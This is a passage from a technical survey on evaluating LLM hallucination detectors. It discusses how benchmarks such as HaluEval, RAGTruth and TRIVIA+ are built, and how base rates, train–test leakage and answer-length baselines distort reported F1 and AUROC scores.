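Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built the largest part of *HaluEval* from existing datasets for question answering, dialogue and news summarisation, drawing 10,000 examples from each. For each question, they gave ChatGPT the correct answer and some relevant text, and told it to write an answer that sounds plausible but is wrong. The instructions described four kinds of error, such as contradicting the text or misunderstanding the question. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers from differently structured prompts and picked the more plausible one.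 For example, the correct answer to a question about a politician's party is "Conservative" and the hallucinated one is "Labour Party".

The common version of the question-answering part contains a faithful and a hallucinated answer to each of the 10,000 questions, so its base rate is 50%. Both kinds of answer differ from those a detector would check in use. The hallucinated answers are deliberate falsehoods rather than mistakes, and the faithful ones come from an older dataset rather than from a language model. An FPR measured on the faithful answers is therefore the rate at which a detector flags short reference answers, some only one word long. The two kinds also differ in length and wording, and a detector can use these differences to tell them apart without checking any facts.

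HaluEval's general queries are closer to real use. Li, Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT answer each of 52,000 instructions three times and kept the 5,000 whose answers were least alike. Human annotators found hallucinations in 977 of the responses, or 19.5%. Selecting for dissimilar answers probably made this rate higher than it would be for all 52,000 instructions, although the paper's abstract presents 19.5% as how often ChatGPT hallucinates.

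The difference in base rates makes accuracy on the two parts hard to compare. As a detector, ChatGPT was 62.6% accurate on the question-answering part and 79.4% accurate on the general queries. A detector that never flagged anything would be about 50% accurate on the first and 80.5% on the second, assuming the test used all 5,000 responses. The best of the 11 models tested was 80.4% accurate on the general queries, just below that baseline.

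*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a detector of the same name, introduced HaluBench. The paper describes the set as having 15,000 samples, but the parts it lists add up to 14,900. Of these, 10,000 are from HaluEval's question-answering part and 900 are from RAGTruth. The other 4,000 come in equal numbers from four datasets on finance, Covid-19, biomedical research and reading comprehension. Each of the four contributes 500 reference answers and 500 answers that GPT-4o changed as little as possible to make them inconsistent with the source text. People who checked 50 examples from each dataset agreed with 90% to 96% of the labels.

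If half of the HaluEval items are hallucinated, HaluBench as a whole has a base rate of 48%, but the base rate in its RAGTruth part is only 17.8% (160 of 900). GPT-4o had an accuracy of 87.9% on the HaluEval items, about 38 percentage points better than never flagging, and 84.3% on the RAGTruth items, only about two points better. The overall accuracy of 86.5% that Ravi and colleagues report for GPT-4o is the plain average over the six parts, so it doesn't show this difference.

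Only the RAGTruth part of HaluBench, 6% of the total, consists of freely generated answers, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat the whole set that way. On their HaluBench sample, two detectors trained on hidden states reached AUROCs of about 0.91, while on RAGTruth all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. They take the HaluBench result as evidence that the two detectors work on freely generated text, but the detectors may instead have learned to tell reference answers from altered ones.

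*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids these problems by using ordinary model output. It contains 17,790 responses from six models, which were given source material and asked to answer everyday questions, describe businesses or summarise news. This setting is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) because in practice a search system usually supplies the source material. Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated passages in each response, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. For 91.8% of responses, the first two agreed on whether there was any hallucination.

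The models were not told to make mistakes, but the prompts came from the researchers rather than real users, and the models date from 2023. The labels are also strict. A true statement counts as a hallucination if the source does not support it, and so does reading an empty data field as "no". Both cases carry extra marks, so other researchers can relabel them. A detector that checks whether statements are true, rather than whether the source supports them, would miss some of these positives.

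RAGTruth's base rate is 43.1% overall, but it ranges from 27.6% for summaries of recent news to 68.6% for business descriptions. In question answering, 4.9% of GPT-4's responses contain a hallucination, compared with 51.6% of those from the smallest Llama 2 model. A detector could therefore do well on the pooled set partly by recognising which task or model a response came from. On business descriptions, GPT-4-turbo, prompted as a detector, had an F1 of 0.78, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%, which is about what flagging every response would give.

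The base rate also differs between RAGTruth's splits. In question answering, it is 29.1% overall but 17.8% in the test split. Niu and colleagues say they chose the test questions at random, but chance would rarely produce such a large gap. Anyone who sets a threshold on the training split should therefore also check the test split's base rate.

### Separating the two effects in published results

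Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, ran the same types of detector on HaluEval and on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Their results can be used to separate the effect of the mix of hallucinated and correct answers from the effect of the items themselves. In the table below, the judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a fixed prompt, SelfCheckGPT uses a small GPT-4 model, and the fine-tuned detector is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained separately for each test set. The FPRs were calculated from the published precision and recall. The last column shows what each detector's F1 would be at RAGTruth's base rate of 17.8% if its recall and FPR were the same as on HaluEval.

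| Detector | Recall and FPR on HaluEval | F1 on HaluEval | Recall and FPR on RAGTruth | F1 on RAGTruth | F1 expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.87, 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.86, 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.85, 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.94, 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.99, 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.70, 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The judge's F1 is about 0.21 lower on RAGTruth than on HaluEval. The lower base rate explains the whole drop, since the judge's recall hardly changes and its FPR is slightly lower on RAGTruth. The base rate explains almost none of the fine-tuned detector's drop. That detector separates HaluEval's constructed answers nearly perfectly but misses 30% of the natural hallucinations in RAGTruth. The base rate and the change of items both affect SelfCheckGPT, but the change of items has the larger effect. Its F1 on RAGTruth is close to the 0.30 that flagging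 every answer would give.

Only the judge is the same detector on both sets. Chen and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned model for each set, and chose the thresholds for it and for SelfCheckGPT to maximise F1. Differences in these two detectors' recall and FPR between the sets therefore also reflect different thresholds. Even so, no threshold gave SelfCheckGPT an F1 above 0.34 on RAGTruth.

At a 2% base rate, the fine-tuned detector would have a precision of about 95% with its recall and FPR from HaluEval, but about 15% with those from RAGTruth. The judge's precision would be similar with either set, at 7% and 8%.

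Chen and colleagues conclude that constructed hallucinations are easier to detect than natural ones. Their results support this for the detector trained on constructed hallucinations, but not for the judge, whose recall is almost the same on both kinds. Comparing F1 scores makes the effect look more uniform across detectors than it is, because hallucinations are rarer in RAGTruth, which lowers every detector's F1 there.

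### TRIVIA+

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues list seven properties that a good test set should have:

- hallucinations that occurred naturally
- test labels that people have verified
- tasks with long source texts, as in RAG
- training labels with realistic errors
- both contradictions of the source and claims that the source does not support
- answers from several generators
- material from several domains

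None of the 23 earlier sets in the comparison meets all seven requirements, because none includes the required ready-made training labels with realistic errors. This matters more to someone studying how to train a detector than to someone testing a finished one. The seven requirements do not include a realistic base rate, or faithful answers that resemble those in real use.

Chen and colleagues built the TRIVIA+ test set to meet all seven criteria. It contains 3,224 answers, 35% of them hallucinated, with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. An unnamed commercial model answered questions from five existing datasets. Chen and colleagues kept the questions for which its answer shared very little wording with the reference answer (a ROUGE score below 0.1), expecting more hallucinations among them. Two smaller models, Gemma-7b and Mixtral 8x7b, then answered the same questions. Between two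 and six annotators labelled each sentence, and an answer counts as hallucinated if any of its sentences does.

The answers are natural, but the filter changes both the proportion of hallucinations and the kinds of answers in the test set. A correct answer passes the filter only if its wording differs greatly from the reference, so the remaining faithful answers may be unusual. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that subtle errors in otherwise familiar wording may be under-represented. They found that detectors' AUROCs differed by at most 0.05 between answers with more and less overlap with the reference, but this comparison cannot include the questions that the filter removed.

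The simplest detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted as a judge without examples, did best on TRIVIA+, with an F1 of 0.694. The same judge with three examples in its prompt scored 0.692, SelfCheckGPT at most 0.675, and the fine-tuned model 0.663. These differences are small, and flagging everything would give about 0.52. With a recall of 0.82 and a false positive rate of about 0.29, the judge would have a precision of only about 5% at a 2% base rate.

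This differs from the earlier results of Niu and colleagues, whose fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.68 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4-turbo as a judge. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models and a more careful prompt explain the change. However, their judge beat their fine-tuned detector only on the new test set. On RAGTruth the detector still led, by 0.67 to 0.62, though the gap was smaller than before. *FlashAttention with Statistics*, which uses different splits, reports 0.655 on TRIVIA+ for a 9-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3.5-9B, close to the 0.674 of the best trained detector.

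Detectors scored lower on longer source texts. The judge's F1 was 0.71 for texts under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000, while the fine-tuned detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. F1 alone does not show how much of the drop is due to harder items and how much to a different base rate of hallucinations among the long texts. The detector ReDeEP could not process between 14% and 22% of the answers because the source texts were too long, so its F1 of about 0.53 was measured on a different set of items with shorter source texts.

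TRIVIA+ also has four sets of labels that contain errors. A language model produced one set. The other three have an error rate of 15%. One uses all the labels of an annotator who disagreed with the final decision, another replaces some final labels with individual annotators' dissenting labels, and the third flips labels at random.

The kind of errors in the test labels can matter more than their number. The judge with three examples had an F1 of 0.69 against the human labels but 0.93 against the language model's verdicts, because those verdicts came from a similar judge and shared its mistakes. Randomly flipping test labels lowered the F1 to 0.61. Errors in the training labels had a smaller effect, reducing the fine-tuned detector's F1 from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64. In this training experiment, random flips lowered F1 as much as the other kinds of error did, despite the claim in the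 paper's introduction that realistic errors are more harmful than random ones.

### Refusals

Test sets also differ in how they handle answers such as "I don't know". *OpenHalDet* excludes them, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. A user might prefer to count them as faithful, since an answer that makes no claim cannot mislead anyone.

Suppose a generator answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gives false answers to 300 and declines to answer 100. The detector flags 60 of the correct answers and 240 of the false ones. It also flags 95 of the refusals, perhaps because they express uncertainty.

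| Treatment of refusals | Base rate | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 33% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Counted as hallucinated | 40% | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Counted as faithful | 30% | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The detector and its flags are the same in every row. If it flagged only 5 of the refusals, counting all the refusals as hallucinated would reduce recall to 0.61 instead of raising it. This could happen with a detector that flags disagreement between repeated answers, because a model may decline in much the same way each time.

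The precision formula cannot convert one row of the table into another, because including or excluding refusals changes which responses are tested as well as the proportion that are hallucinations. Excluding refusals also omits responses that a deployed detector has to score. Authors can avoid the problem by reporting how many refusals there were and how many of them the detector flagged.

Scores on datasets with the same name may not be comparable across papers. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues include HaluEval and RAGTruth, but use newer models to generate the responses and GPT-4o-mini to label them. Their versions therefore have different items and base rates from those in the original papers.

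### Why balanced sets are still useful

A balanced test set can measure recall with far fewer labels than a random sample. At a 2% base rate, finding 500 hallucinated answers would require labelling about 25,000 random ones. A constructed set can supply 500 hallucinated and 500 faithful answers with little labelling. Selecting which answers to label also reduces the labelling needed. TRIVIA+ contains about 1,130 hallucinated answers among 3,224. If hallucinations were as rare as in GPT-4's responses on RAGTruth's question-answering task (4.9%), finding that many in a random sample would have required labelling about 23,000 answers.

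Balancing a test set does little to improve the estimate of the FPR, because faithful answers are easy to find when hallucinations are rare. At a 2% base rate, a random sample of 500 answers from real use contains about 490 faithful ones. Developers can therefore measure recall on a set with many hallucinations and the FPR on a random sample of the answers they want to monitor. This removes the main source of error in the worked example, where the faithful answers in use were harder than those in the test set. The measured recall may still be wrong if the hallucinations in the test set are unlike those in use.

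Even without labels, a developer can detect a large change in the FPR by counting flags. If the detector flags a share q of all answers and the base rate is π, the FPR is at least (q − π) / (1 − π), its value when every hallucinated answer is flagged, and precision is at most π / q. In the example with harder faithful answers, the detector flags 21.2% of the stream. A developer who knows that only about 2% of answers are hallucinated can infer that the FPR is at least 19.6%, about twice the test-set value, and that precision is at most 9.4%.

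## Training and testing on text from the same generator

A detector's score also depends on what its test set shares with its training data. Researchers often split one dataset at random, train the detector on one part and test it on another. If a single model wrote all the hallucinated text, the detector can learn that model's style, its typical errors and traces of its prompt. These recur in the test set but may be absent from another generator's text.

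### Four kinds of leakage

Leakage here means that training and test data share something the detector will not find in real use. The most obvious case is a shared generator. If ChatGPT wrote every wrong answer in the collection, ChatGPT's habits, such as a favourite phrase or a tendency to swap one name for another, become signs of hallucination.

The same question or source document can also appear in both the training and test sets. HaluEval's question-answering part pairs each correct answer with a wrong one. If a random 70% of the answers are used for training, the other answer to a test question is in the training set about 70% of the time. A detector that has memorised the correct answer can then classify the test answer as wrong simply because it differs. RAGTruth contains responses from six models to each prompt, so under the same kind of split, 99.8% of test items would have at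 least one other response to the same prompt in the training set.

A third kind of leakage comes from the labels. When one judge model labels both the training and test sets, a detector can learn the judge's mistakes and be scored as correct for repeating them. A similar problem arises when a detector acts as the judge. Chundru and Biswas trained a small generator to prefer HaluEval's reference answers to its hallucinated ones, then used a detector trained on HaluEval to measure the generator's hallucination rate, which fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. Some of the drop may only reflect the generator learning to write like the reference answers. Chundru and Biswas acknowledge that both models learned from the same source.

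Training and test items can also share a corruption prompt, the instructions that tell a model how to make a text wrong. Changing the model that inserts the errors does not remove this leakage if the instructions stay the same. The fine-tuned detectors in *HalluPeer* were trained on errors that Qwen3-32B inserted into peer reviews. When Mistral and Llama models inserted errors from the same list of error types, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The detectors therefore did not rely much on Qwen's style, but they may still have relied on the kind of edit that the instructions produce.

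Results on authentic reviews suggest that switching to a different generator is only a limited test of a detector. In *HalluPeer*, the best detector had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.85 on constructed NeurIPS reviews, about half of which were hallucinated. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 4%, compared with 22.1% on authentic reviews. The 22.1% came from a version trained on ICLR reviews, so the different training data may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the constructed set uses only reviews that agreed with the meta-review, the summary that informs the final decision. Its faithful reviews may therefore be easier to classify correctly than ordinary ones, whichever model inserts the errors.

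### A random split of HaluEval

Chundru and Biswas took 30,000 items from HaluEval, with equal numbers from question answering, dialogue and summarisation. Half of the items were hallucinated. They randomly assigned 21,000 items to training, 4,500 to validation and 4,500 to testing, so all three sets contain ChatGPT's errors from the same prompts. Chundru and Biswas do not say whether they kept the two answers to each question in the same set.

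Their detector, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DeBERTa-v3, reads the source, the question and the answer. They also tested it on SciFact, a set of expert-written biomedical claims paired with research abstracts.

| Training | Test set | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on HaluEval | HaluEval test split | 0.430 | 0.650 |
| HaluEval | HaluEval test split | 0.915 | 0.977 |
| HaluEval | SciFact | 0.517 | 0.515 |

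On SciFact, the detector's accuracy was 0.349. Of the 106 test claims, 37 were hallucinated, and a detector that flagged every claim would have exactly the same accuracy and F1. The threshold was therefore useless, and the AUROC shows that the detector's ranking of the claims was also close to random.

SciFact also differs from HaluEval in subject and vocabulary, so ChatGPT's style may not be the only reason for the drop. When Chundru and Biswas trained the same DeBERTa model on 484 SciFact examples instead of HaluEval, it reached an AUROC of only 0.582. PubMedBERT, which was pre-trained on biomedical text, reached 0.808 with the same examples. The HaluEval score does not carry over to SciFact, but the SciFact result doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the change of writer.

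To check whether the detector compares answers with their sources, Chundru and Biswas removed the sources from the test items and ran it again. Flagging every answer gives an F1 score of about 0.67. The last column below, calculated from their F1 scores, shows how much of the detector's lead over that baseline remains without the sources.

| Task | F1 with source | F1 without source | Lead that remains |
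|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 | 97% |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Summarisation | 0.96 | 0.73 | 22% |
| All | 0.91 | 0.82 | 63% |

Chundru and Biswas conclude that the detector reasons about whether the source supports the answer and does not exploit surface patterns. The summarisation result supports this, but the question-answering result suggests otherwise, because the detector does almost as well there without the source. They suggest this is because many wrong answers contain implausible names or numbers, but differences in length and wording could also explain it. The test may also understate how much the answers alone reveal, because the detector was trained with sources, and one trained without them might do better.

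The random split supports the narrower claim that the detector can separate ChatGPT's deliberate errors from HaluEval's faithful items when it has seen thousands of similar examples. Researchers can also use the split to compare versions of a detector on this material, although they should interpret small differences with care. Averaging 20 passes over each item raised F1 by 0.016, but Chundru and Biswas reported a larger difference, 0.95 instead of 0.915, when they retrained the basic model on all the training data to plot a learning curve.

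### Stricter splits

| Design | What training and test data still share | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of items | Generator, prompts and labelling rule, and often questions or sources | Performance on more items of the same kind |
| Split by question or source | Generator, prompts and labelling rule | Performance on new questions within the same collection |
| Held-out generator | Labelling rule, and often questions and corruption prompt | Performance on another model's text for the same task |
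| Held-out dataset | Whatever the two datasets have in common | Performance on one other dataset |

Splitting by question requires a rule for deciding which items belong together. *FlashAttention with Statistics* links two HaluBench source texts if at least 30% of the five-word sequences in the shorter one also occur in the other. Linked texts form a group, and every item in a group goes to the same split. The 904 test answers come from 546 groups.

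Datasets with different names can overlap too. About two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, so testing a HaluEval-trained detector on HaluBench would mostly repeat the test on HaluEval. Before using TRIVIA+ to choose features, *FlashAttention with Statistics* removed 61 groups of training items because some of their text exactly matched test items in the other benchmarks.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends training or tuning every detector on one dataset and evaluating it on another. This includes methods that need no labelled training examples, because researchers may still use a particular dataset to choose the methods' settings.

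### Scores on unseen generators

Several detectors score almost as well on generators absent from their training data as on generators included in it. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses one fixed language model, the observer, to read the source, question and answer. A simple classifier then scores the observer's hidden states. The method needs only the generator's text, so it can also check models whose internals are not public.

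For each of the six generators in RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues trained one classifier with that generator's responses and another without them, using equally large training sets. Averaged over the generators, AUROC was 0.002 to 0.004 higher when the generator's responses were left out, depending on the observer. But the training data still included the held-out generator's test prompts, with responses from the other five generators. When they also removed those prompts, AUROC was 0.003 lower on average without the generator, and the change for single generators ranged from −0.018 to +0.013. They conclude that leaving out a generator lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02.

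This bound applies to a small, closely related group of six generators. All date from 2023, and three are Llama 2 models of different sizes, so removing one of these three from the training data still leaves text from the other two. All the labels also follow the same annotation rules.

Obeso and colleagues got a similar result with entity probes across five models. A probe that scores one model's activations can check another model's text if the first model reads that text. AUROC on other models' outputs was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC on the model's own outputs. They infer that the probes mostly capture features of factuality that the models share.

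The problem is harder for a detector that reads each generator's hidden states, because two models can represent the same content in very different ways. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on two of the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families and tested them on the third, using eight models and seven benchmarks.

| Detectors | AUROC, unseen model family | AUROC, same model but unseen benchmark |
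|---|---|---|
| Four older trained detectors, including SAPLMA | 0.50–0.52 | 0.64–0.68 |
| CHORD | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| InterrogateLLM, which needs no training | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The older detectors were no better than chance on a new model family, although in a smaller test three of them had worked well on the models they were trained on. They did better when the model stayed the same and only the benchmark changed. This suggests the mismatch between hidden states was the main problem, though Deng and colleagues caution that the training data also differed between the two tests.

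CHORD uses relations between layers, tokens and parts of the hidden state, which vary less from model to model than the raw values. During training, it repeatedly treats one of the training models as unseen and favours updates that also help on that model. Its results show that trained detectors of this kind can work on new generators. Deng and colleagues did not test it on a new model family and a new benchmark at the same time, though someone adopting the detector may face both.

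### Scores on unseen datasets

Changing the dataset often lowers scores more than changing the generator does. When Rathmayr and colleagues tested their RAGTruth-trained classifiers on HaluEval, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, depending on the observer, but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for summaries in RAGTruth. HaluEval's wrong answers are easy to tell from correct ones even without the source, so the high question-answering scores are weaker evidence than they appear.

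*FlashAttention with Statistics* tests five published detectors on the six sources of HaluBench. For each detector that needs tuning, the researchers chose settings on one source, then tested it on the others. The detector Lookback Lens lost 0.15 AUROC on average and fell to near chance (0.51). Two others, RAUQ and INTRYGUE, lost at most 0.01.

A detector can lose little when it is tuned on a different source and still score poorly on some datasets. INTRYGUE had an AUROC of about 0.9 on the HaluEval items but only about 0.4 on the reading-comprehension items, whichever source was used for tuning. On the finance items, no detector scored above 0.53. A paper that claims transfer therefore needs to report the score for each dataset.

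### A fixed threshold on a new generator

Most of these results are AUROCs, which do not show whether a threshold chosen on the old generator still works. A new generator can change the base rate, and can also change recall and FPR by raising or lowering the scores of all its answers.

The table below uses the detector with normally distributed scores, equal spreads and an AUROC of 0.90. The old generator hallucinates in 20% of its answers and the new one in 5%. The detector's threshold gives a recall of 0.80 on the old generator.

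| Generator and scores | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old generator | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| New, scores unchanged | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| New, all scores half a standard deviation higher | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| New, all scores half a standard deviation lower | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

AUROC is the same in every row because the order of the scores does not change. When the scores are higher, the detector flags 35% of the new generator's answers, compared with 29% of the old one's. Someone who judged the two models by how often the detector flags them would conclude that the new one hallucinates more, when it hallucinates a quarter as often.

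Rathmayr and colleagues' results show that a fixed threshold can work poorly. With a threshold of 0.5, their best classifier had an F1 of 0.76 on responses from all six generators combined, 34.9% of which were hallucinated. Its F1 was only about 0.40 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, where 9.3% and 10.2% of responses were hallucinated. Its AUROC for these two models was 0.81 and 0.82, moderately below the six-generator average of 0.86. The training data included responses from both models, so unfamiliar text does not explain the lower scores.

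The lower base rate probably explains much, but not all, of the drop in F1. If precision and recall were equal on the full test set, the same recall and FPR would give an F1 of about 0.52 at a base rate of 10%. The rest of the drop would have to come from a worse operating point on these two generators. Rathmayr and colleagues advise anyone whose base rate differs from RAGTruth's to choose a new threshold.

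### Detection metrics across 37 models

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang et al., 2025) compared six types of detection metric, from word overlap with the source to GPT-4 as a judge, on answers from 37 language models in five families. The metrics correlated weakly with one another and sometimes differed on which models hallucinate less. For example, Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them poor scores for similarity to the source but good scores from GPT-4 and from Critic, a classifier trained on dialogues.

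To test detection accuracy, Kulkarni and colleagues used existing labelled responses from HaluEval and from Begin, a collection of dialogues based on source texts, instead of the 37 models. They scored yes-or-no metrics by weighted F1, which averages the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size.

Critic scored 0.74 to 0.83 on the three parts of Begin, but only 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues and 0.53 on its questions, which is about what random guessing would give. The change of task cannot fully explain the drop, because HaluEval's dialogues are also based on source texts. The way ChatGPT produced HaluEval's hallucinations may be part of the reason. GPT-4 was more consistent, scoring 0.66 to 0.84, and had the best average. But its lead over the metrics with continuous scores is uncertain, because Kulkarni and colleagues measured those by AUPRC instead of F1.

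On two parts of Begin with heavily skewed labels, two of the metrics labelled every response as hallucinated at the threshold with the best weighted F1. The responses they labelled correctly therefore overlapped strongly with those that Critic and GPT-4 labelled correctly, even though the two metrics had not separated any hallucinated responses from faithful ones. The researchers call this result a mirage.

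## Answer length and other trivial baselines

A detector can get a good score without comparing any answer with the facts. If the false answers in a test set are longer than the true ones, counting words will separate many of them, and a detector trained on hidden states may do little more than measure length. Researchers test for this by running a trivial baseline, a detector that cannot check facts, on the same test items and comparing its score with that of the detector they are studying.

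Flagging every answer as a hallucination is a useful baseline for F1, but its AUROC is always 0.50 because every answer gets the same score. A baseline for AUROC has to rank the answers, so it needs a feature that varies between them.

### What each baseline can pick up

| Baseline | What it uses | What a high AUROC may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Number of words, characters or tokens | False answers are longer or shorter than true ones |
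| Word classifier | The words of the answer, without question or source | The style of whoever wrote the false answers |
| Question alone | The question, without the answer | Some questions are harder than others |
| Sequence probability | The generator's probability for the whole answer | The generator's uncertainty, and the answer's length |

A word classifier counts the words and word pairs in an answer, gives less weight to those that occur in many answers, and learns from labelled examples which words and pairs are associated with hallucinations. It may learn that a certain name is usually wrong, but it cannot compare a new answer with its source.

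A classifier that reads only the question has an AUROC of exactly 0.50 on the paired version of HaluEval, because it gives the true and the false answer to each question the same score. It can do much better on answers that models gave to ordinary questions. In the earlier example, knowing only whether the prompt was a citation request or a simple factual question was enough for an AUROC of 0.75.

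Sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, takes little compute but is not a strictly trivial baseline, because a generator's probabilities partly reflect what it learned in training. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that this product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.59 and a 30-token answer has one of 0.04, so the longer answer looks far more suspect even though its tokens are just as probable. Perplexity averages over the tokens, so it is 1.11 for both answers.

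Averaging the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens removes the direct effect of length, but the result may be a weak detector. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison of 22 methods, this average had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.56 on all six test sets.

### Long answers under word-overlap labels

Length can also affect the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* studies this with answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD (a reading-comprehension set, used here without its passages). The prompt asked for answers as brief as possible, either with no examples (zero-shot) or with five examples of short answers (few-shot).

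The overlap rule in the study uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision is the share of the answer's words in that series, recall is the share of the reference's words, and the rule labels an answer as hallucinated if the F1 of the two is below 0.3. Suppose an answer of n words contains the whole of a reference with m words. Its precision is m/n and its recall is 1, so

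ROUGE-L F1 = 2m / (m + n)

An n-word answer that contains every word of an m-word reference has an F1 of 2m/(m + n), which is below the threshold of 0.3 whenever n is more than about 5.7 times m. If the reference is a single word, any answer of six or more words therefore counts as a hallucination, whatever it states. For example, one question in the study asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". A correct 12-word sentence that ends with the year has an F1 of 2/13, or 0.15. Several earlier papers used a threshold of 0.5, which limits answers to three words when the reference is one word.

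The rule also counts some false answers as correct. For example, "23 episodes" shares one of two words with the reference "24 episodes", so its F1 is 0.5, which is high enough to pass.

Mistral often gave long answers despite the request for brevity when the prompt contained no examples. On the search queries, the overlap rule labelled only 7.8% of its zero-shot answers as correct, while the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled 39.0% as correct. So the judge labelled at least 31% of the answers as correct that the overlap rule labelled as hallucinated. With five examples of short answers in the prompt, the two figures were closer, at 20.9% and 35.8%.

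Under such labels, answer length had a higher average AUROC in the zero-shot setting than any of the six published or proposed detectors in the study. Its average was 0.790 for Llama and 0.908 for Mistral. Under the judge's labels, the same length scores had AUROCs of 0.643 and 0.644.

The study's abstract reports that detectors lose up to 45.9% of their performance when the labels come from a judge. This figure is the drop mentioned earlier for perplexity on Mistral's answers to the search queries, from an AUROC of 0.852 to 0.584. The difference of 0.268 is 31% of the starting value, and the paper gets 45.9% by dividing by the lower figure. Another of its tables divides by the higher figure instead, so the same average drop for Llama appears as 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another. (The detector in that case is eRank, which measures how spread out the model's hidden states are.)

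Neither percentage is very informative, because an AUROC of 0.50 is chance. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.352 above chance under the overlap labels and 0.084 above it under the judge, so about three quarters of its apparent advantage over chance disappeared. This was the largest drop among 36 zero-shot comparisons, and in eight of them AUROC rose under the judge. For example, perplexity's AUROC on Llama's TriviaQA answers rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

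### A bias that detector and labels share

Labelling errors do not always favour one detector over another. Santilli and colleagues distinguish errors that are unrelated to a detector's scores from errors that are correlated with them. Let A be the detector's AUROC against the truth, h the share of answers labelled hallucinated that really are, and c the share of answers labelled correct that really are. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the scores, the formula in Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

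measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (h + c − 1)

Labelling errors that are unrelated to the detectors' scores shrink the gap between each detector's AUROC and 0.50 by the same factor. If 90% of the "hallucinated" labels and 90% of the "correct" labels are right, the factor is 0.8, so detectors with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 appear to have 0.82 and 0.74. Both values are too low, but the better detector still ranks first.

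The ranking can change if the detector and the labelling rule depend on the same feature. Suppose 500 answers are short and 500 are long, and 20% of each group are hallucinated, so length doesn't predict hallucination. The labelling rule wrongly marks half of the correct long answers as hallucinated but labels all other answers correctly.

| | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|
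| Short answers | 100 | 400 |
| Long answers | 300 | 200 |

Answer length has an AUROC of 0.71 against these labels, although its true AUROC is 0.50. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 and scores unrelated to length would do worse against the same labels. Half of the answers labelled hallucinated really are hallucinated, and all those labelled correct are correct, so the formula gives the detector an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

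Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods under seven labelling rules, which ranged from word overlap to judge models. They used four models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B) and four question sets. Changing only the labelling rule changed the ranking of the methods. Counting tokens or characters was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when they came from judge models. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and trained classifiers also changed a great deal.

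Four annotators checked each of 450 of the answers, and their judgments agreed most closely with those of the judge models. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using judge models where possible, but their argument applies to any feature that affects both the detector's score and the measure of correctness. Rare words, for example, could make a generator less certain and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

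### Length under a model judge

According to *The Illusion of Progress*, length remains competitive even when a judge supplies the labels. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three question sets, using GPT-4o-mini's labels. The mean and spread of lengths come from ten further answers sampled for each question. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states vary across those samples.

| Score | Llama, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
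|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.644 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten samples | 0.680 | 0.721 | 0.645 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the ten lengths | 0.675 | 0.751 | 0.530 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.725 | 0.784 | 0.570 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.686 | 0.746 | 0.656 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.712 | 0.732 |

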